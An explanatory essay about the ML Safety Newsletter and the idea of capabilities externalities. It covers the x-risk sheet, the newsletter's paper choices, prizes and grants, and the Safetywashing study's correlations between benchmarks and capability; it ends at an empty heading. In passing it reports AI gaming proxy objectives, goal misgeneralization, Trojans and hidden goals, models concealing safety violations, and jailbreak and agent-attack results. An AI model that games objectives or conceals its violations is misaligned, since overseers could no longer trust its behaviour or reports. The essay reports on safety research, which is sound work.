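# The ML Safety Newsletter and the Idea of Capabilities Externalities in Safety Research

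## What a capabilities externality is, and the argument for avoiding one

The ML Safety Newsletter is a free email newsletter that summarises technical research on making machine-learning (ML) systems safer. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it as a monthly in October 2021. In the first issue, the ML Safety Newsletter's *[MLSN #1]: ICLR Safety Paper Roundup*, he promised to cover empirical safety research in a form "palatable to the broader machine learning research community", meaning people who publish on ML but don't think of themselves as safety researchers. (ICLR is one of the field's main conferences.) By the ninth issue, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, was publishing the newsletter. Issues have come out less often than monthly. In June 2026, almost five years after the launch, the *ML Safety Newsletter*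 page in Reletter's newsletter directory listed 18 issues and named Hendrycks and Alice Blair as the authors.

The Center for AI Safety has a second newsletter, the *AI Safety Newsletter*, which covers companies, lawsuits, elections and regulation and requires no technical background. The Center introduced it in issue 10 of the *ML Safety Newsletter* as more frequent, broader than technical papers and written for a wider audience. It reached issue 86 on 24 November 2026. The Center recommends the *ML Safety Newsletter* to anyone who wants "highly technical safety news".

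Much research that improves a measure of safety also makes AI systems better at most other things. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) calls this effect a capabilities externality. Hendrycks thinks safety researchers should measure it and, where they can, avoid it. The "x-risk" in the title means existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's long-term potential.

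### Three models and a definition

ML researchers track progress and compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a scoring rule. A safety metric is a number meant to show how safe a model is in one respect, such as how well it detects inputs unlike anything in its training data.

General capabilities are abilities that help with most tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika give as examples accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and sequential decision-making in typical environments. The word "typical" matters because no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all mathematically definable tasks, a result known as the no free lunch theorem. "General" can therefore only mean general across the kinds of task people care about. Skill in a single specialised application, such as climate modelling, does not count.

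A capabilities externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work meant to improve safety. Suppose a researcher wants to improve model A's score on a safety metric. The work could produce model B, which scores higher on the metric but is otherwise no more capable than A, or model C, which makes the same safety gain but is also more capable in general. The externality is the difference in general capabilities between C and A. The term comes from economics, where an externality is an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it, such as factory smoke that reaches the neighbours.

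The worry behind the definition goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 work on existential risk. Bostrom argued that people should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, an idea called differential technological development. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a page from a textbook by the same group, applies this idea to AI, where a single piece of research often affects both safety and capabilities.

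### Why a better safety score may not mean less risk

Hendrycks and Mazeika write that humanity will eventually need capability to reach its full potential, but they start from the premise that capability can help or harm safety. A model that predicts the consequences of its actions more accurately is less likely to cause damage by accident, but it can also do more damage if someone directs it badly. A system that plans over longer periods may avoid irreversible steps, but it can also pursue harder goals.

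To argue that intelligence does not bring good conduct with it, they cite Aristotle and Hume on the difference between moral and intellectual virtues: a person can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. They also cite Stuart Armstrong's 2013 defence of the orthogonality thesis, roughly the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. These arguments are philosophical, and what holds for human virtues may not hold for trained networks. There was also some experimental support from a study that the ML Safety Newsletter had reported on in its first issue. The study looked at proxy gaming, in which a model exploits flaws in a stand-in objective at the expense of the real one. The problem appeared in a traffic simulator, a COVID response simulator, an Atari game and a simulated blood-glucose controller, and larger networks could game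 the proxy more aggressively.

The next step concerns the gap between one metric and total risk. A better safety score makes people safer if everything else stays the same, but with model C everything else does not stay the same. The notional formula that Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow from risk analysis makes this easier to see:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

Here the hazard is the source of danger, exposure is how far people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. Monitoring tools mostly reduce exposure. If a new monitoring method halved exposure, and the extra capability that came with it doubled the hazard, the risk would be back where it began, although the researcher could truthfully report a large gain on the safety metric. (The multiplication signs only indicate that the factors interact, so nobody should put real numbers in.)

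Hendrycks and Mazeika call it obvious that work on general capabilities is not neglected, and some of that work improves safety metrics without anyone intending it. For example, pretraining, in which a model learns from a large general dataset before it learns a particular task, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness and monitoring. Safety gains of this kind will arrive whether or not a safety researcher works on them. They may account for part of model C's gain *x*, in which case the researcher has added less than the full *x*. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore conclude that safety research should improve safety "more than it would have been improved by default".

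### A weaker and a stronger demand

This argument supports two policies that are easily confused. The weaker is that researchers should improve the safety-capabilities balance, meaning how safe a system is relative to how capable it is. They would report both the safety metric and the capabilities externality, and try to show that total risk has gone down. Hendrycks and Mazeika use the word "ratio" loosely for this balance, since no one could calculate a ratio of two quantities that have no natural unit or zero point.

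The stronger policy, which they describe as more precautionary, is the minimal-externalities rule that safety researchers should aim for work with little or no effect on general capabilities. A method that improves safety a lot and capabilities modestly would break this rule, though the weaker policy would allow it.

The Center for AI Safety has adopted something close to the stronger policy for its own work. According to its *Research Projects* page, it does not pursue research that improves safety "as a result of improving a model's underlying general capabilities". Read literally, this is narrower than the minimal-externalities rule, because it excludes projects that improve safety by improving capabilities but allows projects that produce some capability gains as a by-product.

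Neither policy calls for making models worse. Developers will be tempted to leave out a safety method that greatly reduces performance, and Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to reduce these losses. The stronger policy also need not be absolute. If safety research could not advance at all without more capable models, the case for accepting externalities would improve.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also warn against a "safety vs. capabilities" framing, which they think would be counterproductive. They want capabilities researchers to concentrate on AI's potential benefits and safety researchers to concentrate on its tail risks, the unlikely but very damaging outcomes. The two groups would work together much as security engineers work with other software engineers.

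Hendrycks and Mazeika answer two objections to the rule. Some researchers say that certain long-term safety problems are impossible to study without better reasoning or truth-finding abilities, so safety researchers must help build those abilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can already study plenty of important and neglected problems with existing models (their appendix describes twelve), and that safety researchers can let the rest of the field build the capabilities and then use them. The other objection comes from teams who believe they have the best motives and must therefore reach powerful AI before anyone else. Hendrycks and Mazeika call a large and lasting lead over the whole field "highly dubious", and add that even a team with such a lead might reduce risk more by putting the extra resources into safety research.

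The reply about open problems is better supported than the reply to the racing argument, since readers can go through the twelve problems and judge for themselves. Its strength can change over time, because it depends on how much useful safety work current models allow. The reply to the racing argument is mostly a judgement about competition between laboratories, and Hendrycks and Mazeika offer no evidence for it beyond its plausibility.

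### Anomaly detection on ImageNet

Their worked example is anomaly detection, which means flagging inputs that differ from what a model has learned to handle. It counts as a safety problem because a system that detects an unfamiliar situation can hand control to a person or fall back on a cautious default.

The test uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and gives each model two scores. The first is accuracy, the share of photographs the model labels correctly, which stands in for general capabilities. The second is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which measures how well the model separates anomalies from normal images. The detector gives every image an anomaly score, and AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation.

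Among standard models, those that classify images more accurately are also better at spotting anomalies. A researcher could therefore report progress on anomaly detection just by training a better image classifier, which would move the model up the existing trendline between the two scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that such a model is no safer than it would have been by default.

Extended to 100% accuracy, the trendline reaches only about 88% AUROC. If the trend held, even a classifier that never mislabelled a photograph would rank the normal image as more suspicious than the anomalous one in roughly 12 of every 100 such pairs. Doing better would require shifting the line upwards, so that a model of a given accuracy detects more anomalies. The 88% figure is extrapolated from models from 2022 and earlier on one task, and a different set of anomalies would give a different figure, but the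 argument holds for any figure below 100%.

Researchers can shift the line in practice. Many detection methods leave the trained classifier alone and change only how they compute an anomaly score from its outputs, so accuracy doesn't change and the measured externality is zero. Outlier Exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, instead includes a varied set of real outliers in the detector's training. This makes the detector much better at catching kinds of anomaly that were absent from its training.

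### Truthfulness and human preferences

With anomaly detection, the capability and the safety goal can at least be scored separately. Some other safety goals include a capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of truthfulness, which they divide into accuracy, calibration and honesty. A model is accurate if what it represents as true is true. It is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is honest if its output agrees with its own internal representation.

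Honesty and accuracy are different properties. A model that represents Sydney as the capital of Australia and outputs "Sydney" is honest but inaccurate. If it instead represents Canberra as the capital and still outputs "Sydney", it is dishonest even though its internal representation is accurate. Accuracy is a general capability, and a model trained to be as accurate as possible about everything would be a general research tool that could, among other things, help build stronger AI. On this view, a researcher who wants a clear safety gain should therefore work on calibration and honesty and leave accuracy to others.

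Hendrycks and Mazeika draw a similar distinction within the idea of teaching AI systems what people want. By 2022 developers were training language models on human preferences. People compared a model's outputs on tasks such as summarisation, question-answering and code generation, and developers then trained the model to favour the kind of output people liked. Researchers often called this learning "human values". Hendrycks and Mazeika object that such data mostly records task preferences, and that users prefer smarter models. If people usually choose the better summary, training on their choices largely teaches the model to write better summaries. Companies had long collected the same kind of feedback to improve search, advertising and machine translation, with no safety purpose.

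They propose modeling values that do not depend on the task instead. These include intrinsic goods, such as pleasure, knowledge and friendship, and the factors that ethical theories weigh, such as a parent's special obligations to a child. They expect smaller externalities because a model of these values contains much less information about how to do general tasks well. That expectation is reasonable but not guaranteed, because someone who modeled consequentialist ethics by building a better predictor of consequences would again be building general capabilities.

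### Measuring an externality

Because intuition is a poor guide here, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effects in two steps. Researchers first measure how much the method improves a safety metric, such as AUROC in anomaly detection or accuracy under deliberate attack. They then measure its effect on metrics that correlate with general capabilities, such as ImageNet accuracy or reward in Atari games. Together, the two results show whether the method improved the balance between safety and capabilities. Researchers who follow the stricter rule can also check whether the effect on capabilities is close to zero.

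The second step measures only the capabilities that somebody thought to test, and only the effect of the method in its current form. It cannot detect whether other people will later use the idea for something else. To address that, the paper offers the x-risk sheet, a fifteen-item questionnaire that authors can fill in and attach to their papers. Items 9 to 14 deal with capabilities. Items 9 and 10 need written answers, and items 11 to 14 are tick-boxes.

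| Item | What authors have to answer |
|---|---|
| 9. Overview | How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities? |
| 10. Red teaming | In what way could it hasten general capabilities or the onset of existential risks? |
| 11. General tasks | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? |
| 12. General goals | Does it help with general aims such as prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions? |
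| 13. Correlation with general aptitude | In people, does general cognitive ability or educational attainment strongly predict the skill in question? |
| 14. Safety via capabilities | Does it advance safety along with, or as a consequence of, other capabilities? |

A tick is evidence against a project, but not conclusive evidence. Item 12 is the broadest. It includes helpfulness and instruction-following, so much of what AI companies call alignment work would get a tick.

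The paper includes completed sheets for five published papers as examples. One concerns adversarial training, a 2018 method that trains an image classifier on inputs with small, worst-case distortions to make it harder for attackers to fool. Item 9 is easy to answer because the method lowers accuracy on normal images and makes training take more computation. Under item 10, Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that other researchers had used adversarial training to improve language models' overall performance. They treat this as a one-off with little further potential, and leave items 11 and 12 unticked.

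The sheet for Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games with moral labels on the player's possible actions, contains a similar admission. To run their experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to generate text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently, which is a contribution to capabilities research. They also left item 12 unticked, because other tools already gave a similar speed-up. Outlier Exposure could contribute to active learning, in which a model's uncertainty determines which examples people label next. According to its sheet, little had carried over so far, and item 12 is unticked there as well.

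Each of these judgments is defensible on its own. But in all three sheets, Hendrycks and Mazeika identified a way the safety work could advance general capabilities, then judged it too minor to tick a box. They also co-wrote both Jiminy Cricket and Outlier Exposure.

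## How the criterion shaped what the newsletter covered

Hendrycks has also applied the criterion to whole fields of research. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he and a co-author ask two questions about each of twelve research areas. The first is whether general progress in AI would help with the problem, and so shrink it without any safety research. The second is whether progress on the problem would make AI more capable in general, which would be a capabilities externality.

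The research areas fall under four headings, which the ML Safety Newsletter also uses and explains in issue 5. Robustness research makes systems resilient to attackers and unusual situations. Monitoring research detects malicious use and unexpected behaviour in models. Alignment research builds models that represent human values and pursue them safely. Systemic safety research uses ML against wider risks, such as cyberattacks.

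| Heading | Area | Does general progress help? | Does the work raise general capabilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Power-averseness (models avoid gaining more power than they need) | No, it probably hurts | No, it restricts what a model can do |
| Alignment | Honesty | Little evidence that it does | Avoidable, though lie detection might expose hidden knowledge |
| Alignment | Moral decision-making | Yes | Avoidable if researchers don't model task preferences |
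| Alignment | Automated moral philosophy | Yes | Little if well directed, a lot if not |
| Robustness | Resisting adversarial inputs | Barely | Rarely for images; adversarial text written by people seems to |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | Somewhat | Especially easy to avoid |
| Monitoring | Interpretable uncertainty | Often, though some methods hurt | Not by default |
| Monitoring | Trojans (hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | No known effect | Unlikely |
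| Monitoring | Transparency | No, models have become more opaque | Not at present |
| Systemic safety | Cyberdefence | It could | Mostly engineering, with little effect |
| Systemic safety | Forecasting and decision-making | Better retrieval could help | Mostly engineering, but the verdict is tentative |
| Systemic safety | Cooperation between AI systems | Uncertain | Some approaches do; others should avoid it |

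None of the twelve areas fails, but Hendrycks and his co-author had restricted the list to problems "where it is possible to avoid capabilities externalities". Some verdicts also describe the research they hoped for more than the research under way. Nobody was working on automated moral philosophy, for instance, so its verdict is a prediction. Transparency passes because its insights had not yet helped anyone improve a model, so that verdict might have to change if transparency research became more useful.

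Hendrycks and his co-author tell safety researchers to use measures that isolate calibration. The Brier score, a common way to grade probability estimates, mixes calibration with accuracy, so a model can get a better score by becoming more accurate, even if its confidence is no better calibrated.

They also leave some problems off the main list, such as how to control the subgoals that parts of an AI system may come to pursue at the expense of the system's main objective. They think capabilities must advance further before researchers can make progress on this problem. This is a small concession to the objection that some safety problems need more capable models first.

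### What the newsletter gives as its aim

The four headings are older than these verdicts. In the first issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, in October 2021, Hendrycks sorted papers into robustness, monitoring, alignment and "external safety", which later issues replaced with systemic safety. The headings group papers by the kind of problem they address, and a paper under any of them could have large or small externalities.

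Issues 1 to 3, 5 to 10, 16, 18 and 19 of the ML Safety Newsletter do not mention capabilities as a criterion for choosing papers. The early issues only repeat the aim Hendrycks announced at the launch. Issue 9 comes closest to a selection rule, with the remark that the newsletter "normally provides examples of empirically based ML safety papers".

Many of the newsletter's choices would satisfy the criterion even if it had played no part in selecting them. Issue 3 covers Trojans, a new dataset for anomaly detection, and a calibration method that gives up a little accuracy for a large gain in calibration. Hendrycks had worked on anomaly detection for years, and a newsletter about robustness and monitoring would probably have carried these papers without the criterion. The same issue features a benchmark for teaching agents through preferences about their behaviour, which is closer to the task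 preferences that Hendrycks later warned about than to the lasting human values he recommended modeling.

The newsletter much more often discusses whether general progress will solve a safety problem. The first issue reported that a language model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a network learns) did 17% worse than one with 125 million on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Hendrycks concluded that simply training more capable models might make the problem worse. Issue 5 advertised a $250,000 prize for finding more tasks on which language models get worse as they improve overall. General progress is unlikely to make work on such problems redundant, but the work could still have capabilities externalities.

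### Goal misgeneralization

Of the twelve issues of the ML Safety Newsletter, only issue 6, from 2022, uses the term "capabilities externalities". The term appears in a discussion of a paper on goal misgeneralization, in which an AI agent learns the wrong goal even though its developers specified the right one.

Alignment researchers often worry about specification, meaning whether the objective developers write down captures what people want. If developers reward a chatbot for engagement, it may learn to show clickbait. The paper argues that a correct specification isn't enough. In its examples, agents receive correct feedback and perform reasonably well in training, but learn a goal that only happens to fit the training environment. When conditions change, they pursue that goal with poor or even harmful results.

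The paper distinguishes goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization, in which an agent breaks down or behaves incompetently in new conditions. It argues that goal misgeneralization is more worrying because an agent that actively pursues the wrong goal affects the world more than one that fails passively. The newsletter's writers saw value in a clean distinction because it might let researchers improve alignment without capabilities externalities, but they doubted that the distinction would hold in more capable agents.

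Their argument concerns what they call recovery routines. In 2022, agents that met unfamiliar conditions often got stuck or behaved randomly, so the failure was easy to recognise as a lack of capability. A more advanced robot will have routines for recovering, so if it falls over, it will get up and carry on towards its objective. Suppose a robot uses a deep network to understand its goal, and the network misreads an unfamiliar instruction. The robot might freeze if it had no recovery routines, but with them it would competently carry out the wrong instruction. The network makes the same mistake in both cases, but the second looks like goal misgeneralization. Researchers could then reduce goal misgeneralization by building networks that make fewer mistakes in general, which is capabilities research.

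The writers use Albert Einstein to show that the distinction is difficult even for people. They say he described his involvement in the Manhattan Project as the greatest mistake of his life. He may have had the wrong goal, to build nuclear weapons, or he may have made an error of capability by pursuing a good goal, to benefit humanity, without predicting the suffering that would follow.

They conclude that the concept may be too broad, and that work on it "may serve to further capabilities" unless someone clarifies the distinction. They suggest two narrower problems. Researchers could make models of human values more robust to unforeseen circumstances and to systems that try to exploit their flaws. They could also build uncertainty into agents, so that they act cautiously when they may have misunderstood their goals.

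A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a different test, which the paper discusses briefly. Under this test, a failure is misalignment if the model "knew" that its designers would not want what it was doing. The commenter admitted that the test mostly didn't work for the models of the time, but expected it to work for more powerful ones.

The test handles both of the newsletter's hard cases. The robot that misread its instruction did not know that it was doing anything unwanted, so its failure was one of capability. On the second reading of Einstein's mistake, his failure was also one of capability. Researchers would still need a way to find out what a model knows, and by 2026 they had made some progress. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the lead item of the newsletter's issue 19, OpenAI researchers train GPT-5 to report its own violations of safety policy. They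 attribute every observed failure to report a violation to confusion rather than deliberate concealment, a distinction close to the one the commenter wanted to draw.

But the reply doesn't fully answer the concern raised in the newsletter. The commenter's test classifies failures after they happen, but a capabilities externality depends on what a research method does to a model. A training method that helped networks generalise better would prevent both kinds of failure and also raise general capabilities, however accurately researchers could label the failures. So the recommendation to work on narrower problems is sensible even if the test works.

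### Papers that fit the criterion badly

In the same issue, the newsletter praised work that would get less credit under Hendrycks and Mazeika's argument. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee about how a model will behave, for example that no change to an image below a certain size will alter its label. One way to get such a guarantee is to classify many copies of the image, each with random noise added, and take the most common label. A refinement called denoised smoothing first cleans the copies with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Carlini and colleagues improved certified robustness on ImageNet by 14 percentage points "by simply using a higher-performing diffusion model and classifier".

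Carlini and colleagues didn't have to make the image generator or the classifier more capable, so their own externality was probably close to zero and the paper passes the minimal-externalities rule. It does less well against the requirement that safety research achieve more than would have happened by default. Other researchers were going to build better image generators and classifiers anyway, and much of the gain came from those better models. Carlini and colleagues still had to show that the substitution worked, which is useful to know, but the newsletter's writers didn't discuss how much of the 14-point gain to credit to safety research.

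The result, like a later one, is also hard to reconcile with the verdict that general progress barely helps adversarial robustness. In issue 10, the Center for AI Safety reported on a benchmark of eighteen new kinds of attack on image classifiers. Replacing an older standard classifier with a much stronger one raised performance from 1% to 19.1%. The most robust model, trained on a large and varied set of images without any adversarial training, reached 27.7%. General progress had clearly helped, although even the best model failed most of the time.

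Forecasting is a harder case because the safety goal is so close to a general ability. Issue 6 introduced Autocast, a benchmark that tests how well models predict world events, such as whether a nuclear weapon would be detonated in Ukraine by 2023. It supplies news articles sorted by date, so a model has the information a human forecaster would have had at the time. Models answered 65% of yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 92% for human experts and 50% for random guessing. The newsletter argued that the work was valuable because better forecasts could help political leaders avoid rash decisions in situations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

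Prediction is one of the general aims listed on the x-risk sheet, so Autocast should probably get a tick there. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, Hendrycks and his co-author acknowledge the objection that "the essence of intelligence is prediction", and write that people should discourage forecasting research if it seems to be feeding into general capabilities. They reply that forecasting skill and IQ are not strongly related in people. That is some evidence that forecasting is a separate skill, but it may not carry over to language models. Issue 6 presented Autocast without this discussion or any other warning about externalities.

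*MLSN #7* has a similar gap. It describes a method for finding what a language model internally represents as true without relying on the model's outputs. On average, the method was 4% more accurate than the model's ordinary answers. The newsletter's writers called this an exciting step towards honest models, but cautioned that the method might not find what the model really knows and that advanced models might adapt to it. They did not mention that getting more correct answers out of a model is also a gain in accuracy, although *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* had warned that lie detection might expose hidden knowledge and lead to more advanced functionality.

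Sometimes nearly all the progress on a safety task came from general improvement in the models. Issue 8 of the ML Safety Newsletter covers a proposal to use legal standards to specify how AI systems should behave. To test whether language models understood such standards, the researcher asked them to predict how US courts had judged fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in someone else's interest. The original GPT-3 couldn't do this accurately, but the newer GPT-3.5 models could, even though OpenAI had not built them to understand fiduciary duty.

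### The issues of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the newsletter had changed its format. Issues 16, 18 and 19 have no area headings, and each article ends with a short passage called "Why This Matters". The word "externalities" does not appear in any of these three issues. Blair, whose online profile reads "I write the ML Safety Newsletter", has posted recent issues.

Issue 16 of the ML Safety Newsletter returned to forecasting with Prophet Arena, a benchmark from a University of Chicago lab and Kalshi, a company that runs betting markets on future events. Because the events have not happened yet, models cannot have memorised the answers. Most of the AI forecasters were better calibrated and more profitable than the average human on Kalshi, though in 2025 none matched the best humans. These were general-purpose models with access to news searches, so much of the progress since Autocast probably came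 from general capabilities. This doesn't show a capabilities externality, which would require forecasting research to have made models more capable. The newsletter's writers discussed how AI forecasts could help organisations avert danger, but not whether forecasting research had such an externality.

Another article in issue 16 fits the criterion much better. O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous information from models' pretraining data, as did researchers at Anthropic in separate work. O'Brien and colleagues' models kept their average score on four standard benchmarks and became harder to fine-tune for harmful uses. Reporting both results follows the two-step measurement that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend. Any developer would also want to see both before adopting the method.

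The same issue reports that attackers could get leading AI agents to carry out most of the harmful requests in a large test, and that model scale made little difference to this vulnerability. The writers inferred that further scaling was unlikely to fix it, again considering whether general progress would solve the problem.

Issue 17, *Measuring General AI Abilities and Mitigating Deception*, appeared in November 2025. Measuring an ability does not increase it, so the topic fits the criterion, though it differs greatly from the specialised safety metrics of the early issues. Issue 18, *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation*, covers automated attacks, harmful behaviour that models learn from apparently harmless training data, and a way to read hidden goals from a model's internal activity. The articles discuss misuse and better defences, but not whether the methods could make models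 more capable.

Issue 19, from March 2026, comes closest to the old concern. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI built and publicly released an AI agent that looks for security flaws. In a test on a large university network, it outperformed nine of ten professionals. The newsletter's writers called automated cyberoffence dual-use, since defenders can patch the flaws that attackers would exploit, but thought that wide access to it risked significant harm for marginal security benefits. In 2022, Hendrycks and the co-author had told cyberdefence researchers to build detectors and avoid automated penetration testers, which is what this agent is. The two worries differ, however, because a dual-use tool can be dangerous for one specialised skill even if it adds nothing to a model's general capabilities.

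### Prizes and grants

Issue 5 announced $100,000 in prizes for a workshop on ML safety at NeurIPS 2022, one of the field's largest conferences. Half was for the best papers, and half was for papers that discussed how their work related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. To qualify for the second half, entrants had to engage with existing arguments about those risks or with strategies for reducing them. This requirement gave researchers a reason to think about the wider effects of their work, much as the x-risk sheet does. But the published description included no instruction to assess capabilities externalities or keep them small.

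Other prize money followed the criterion only loosely. A $50,000 competition to detect Trojans fit it well. The forecasting competition built on Autocast offered $625,000, although forecasting was the area where Hendrycks had called the verdict tentative. Issue 6 then advertised $500,000 for new safety benchmarks. The announcement asked for ideas that would push research in new directions, but it did not mention capabilities.

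A larger funder, the US National Science Foundation, did limit capabilities work in its grant terms. Issue 9 covered its $20 million programme for AI safety research, which offered grants of up to $800,000. An online announcement of the programme described research with high capabilities externalities as "explicitly out of scope". The terms themselves exclude proposals whose safety benefits come mainly from better results on ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy on standard tasks.

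A commenter objected that this was importantly different. The commenter read the clause as ruling out only work that makes a system safer by removing incompetence that standard metrics already measure. On that reading, it would not clearly rule out work that improves a model's situational awareness (roughly, its understanding of what it is and its circumstances), or research into how models work that turned out to be more useful for capabilities than for safety.

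The commenter's reading fits the wording better because the clause concerns where a safety gain comes from, while a capabilities externality is something else the research produces. A project to train a more accurate image classifier and report the resulting improvement in anomaly detection would be out of scope. But a project that improved anomaly detection another way could still get funding, even if it happened to produce a much more capable classifier.

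## Safetywashing and benchmarks that track capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika warned in 2022 that a safety metric can improve just because models have become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), which they co-wrote, measured how common this is by comparing models' results on dozens of safety benchmarks with the same models' general capabilities. Around half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

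### Two senses of the word

The word "safetywashing" is modelled on "greenwashing", which means making a product look better for the environment than it is. Before 2024, writers on AI risk used it for organisations that appear more concerned with safety than they are. A company that publicised its safety team but gave it little power would be safetywashing in this sense.

Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Some companies want to look responsible, so they report safety metrics that rise with capability, and some researchers describe capabilities work as safety work to win grants. Safetywashing can also happen when everyone involved is sincere, because readers may assume that anything a well-known safety researcher publishes is safety research, even when it is "one reframing and a new author list away" from an ordinary capabilities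 paper.

Accusations of safetywashing in the older sense are hard to settle. People disagree about what good safety work looks like, so critics can accuse anyone whose approach they dislike. Anyone can check part of an accusation in the newer sense by testing whether more capable models score higher on the benchmark.

### How the test works

The main analysis covers 26 open chat models from eight families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. Ren and colleagues analysed 27 base models separately. (A base model has only had pretraining, while a chat model has had further training to follow instructions and hold conversations.) They tested each model on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark, then rescaled every column to the same average and spread so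 that no benchmark counts for more because its results vary more.

The next step reduces each row to a single number, the capabilities score, which is a weighted sum of the model's 12 rescaled results:

Capabilities score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here each z is a result and each w is the weight for that benchmark. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, chooses the weights that spread the models' scores out most, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. The resulting weighted sum is called the first principal component. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest, this sum works as a measure of general capability. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another. Among the chat models, they ran from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen model to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model.

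The first principal component explained 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' results and 78.3% in the base models'. With 12 unrelated benchmarks, it would explain only about 8% in a large sample of models, so a single score for each model summarises much of the benchmark results. This score also rises with training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, with a correlation of 0.97 among base models.

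Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They call the result, a Spearman correlation, the capabilities correlation. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (identical orders). They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Five models take two safety tests, and rank 1 is the lowest.

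| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test X | Rank on safety test Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 2 |

When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks. For test X, the differences are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so S is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For test Y, they are 2, 3, 2, 0 and 3, so S is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Test X therefore ranks the models mostly in order of capability, while the more capable models do slightly worse on test Y.

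### Which benchmarks track capability

Ren and colleagues give two reference points for a high correlation. Scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams that test similar skills, correlate at about 0.82. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark whose correlation with capability is in that range is about as closely related to capability as the capability benchmarks are to each other. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low.

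These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older models | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
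| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| GCG | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful, power-seeking play in text games | −0.46 to −0.53 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

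The negative result for WMDP is almost automatic, because models score worse on the benchmark for answering hazardous questions correctly, and more capable models can answer more of them. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that capability makes models safer overall.

Whether calibration tracks capability depends on the metric. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions, while the correlation for a measure of calibration error alone was only 0.20. Hendrycks and his co-author had already warned against the Brier score, which is the sum of calibration error and a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence, and another is right 90% of the time and always states 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, and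 lower is better. A developer could cite the second score as evidence of better calibration when only accuracy had improved.

Ren and colleagues also give a real example. The bias benchmark BBQ includes ambiguous questions, which test whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and a comparison set in which the text contains the answer. Scores on the comparison set have a capabilities correlation of 0.77, as one might expect from a reading test. BBQ's designers made the purpose of the comparison set clear, but Google DeepMind still reported scores on it as a safety metric for its Gemma models.

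The robustness results support Ren and colleagues' view that researchers should measure a benchmark's correlation with capability instead of relying on argument. The same arguments for and against robustness research apply to ANLI and GCG, yet one benchmark correlates positively with capability and the other negatively. Ren and colleagues also claim that intuitive arguments are a poor predictor of these correlations in general. That is harder to accept, because they report no experiment in which people predicted the correlations beforehand. Two of Hendrycks and Mazeika's own arguments from 2022, that human-preference data largely rewards smarter models and that truthfulness includes accuracy, matched the measured correlations fairly well.

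The "around half" figure also leaves out much of the field. Ren and colleagues did not cover transparency, anomaly detection or Trojans, which lacked well-established benchmarks. Hendrycks had thought capabilities externalities were unlikely or easy to avoid in these areas.

### Differences between the two versions

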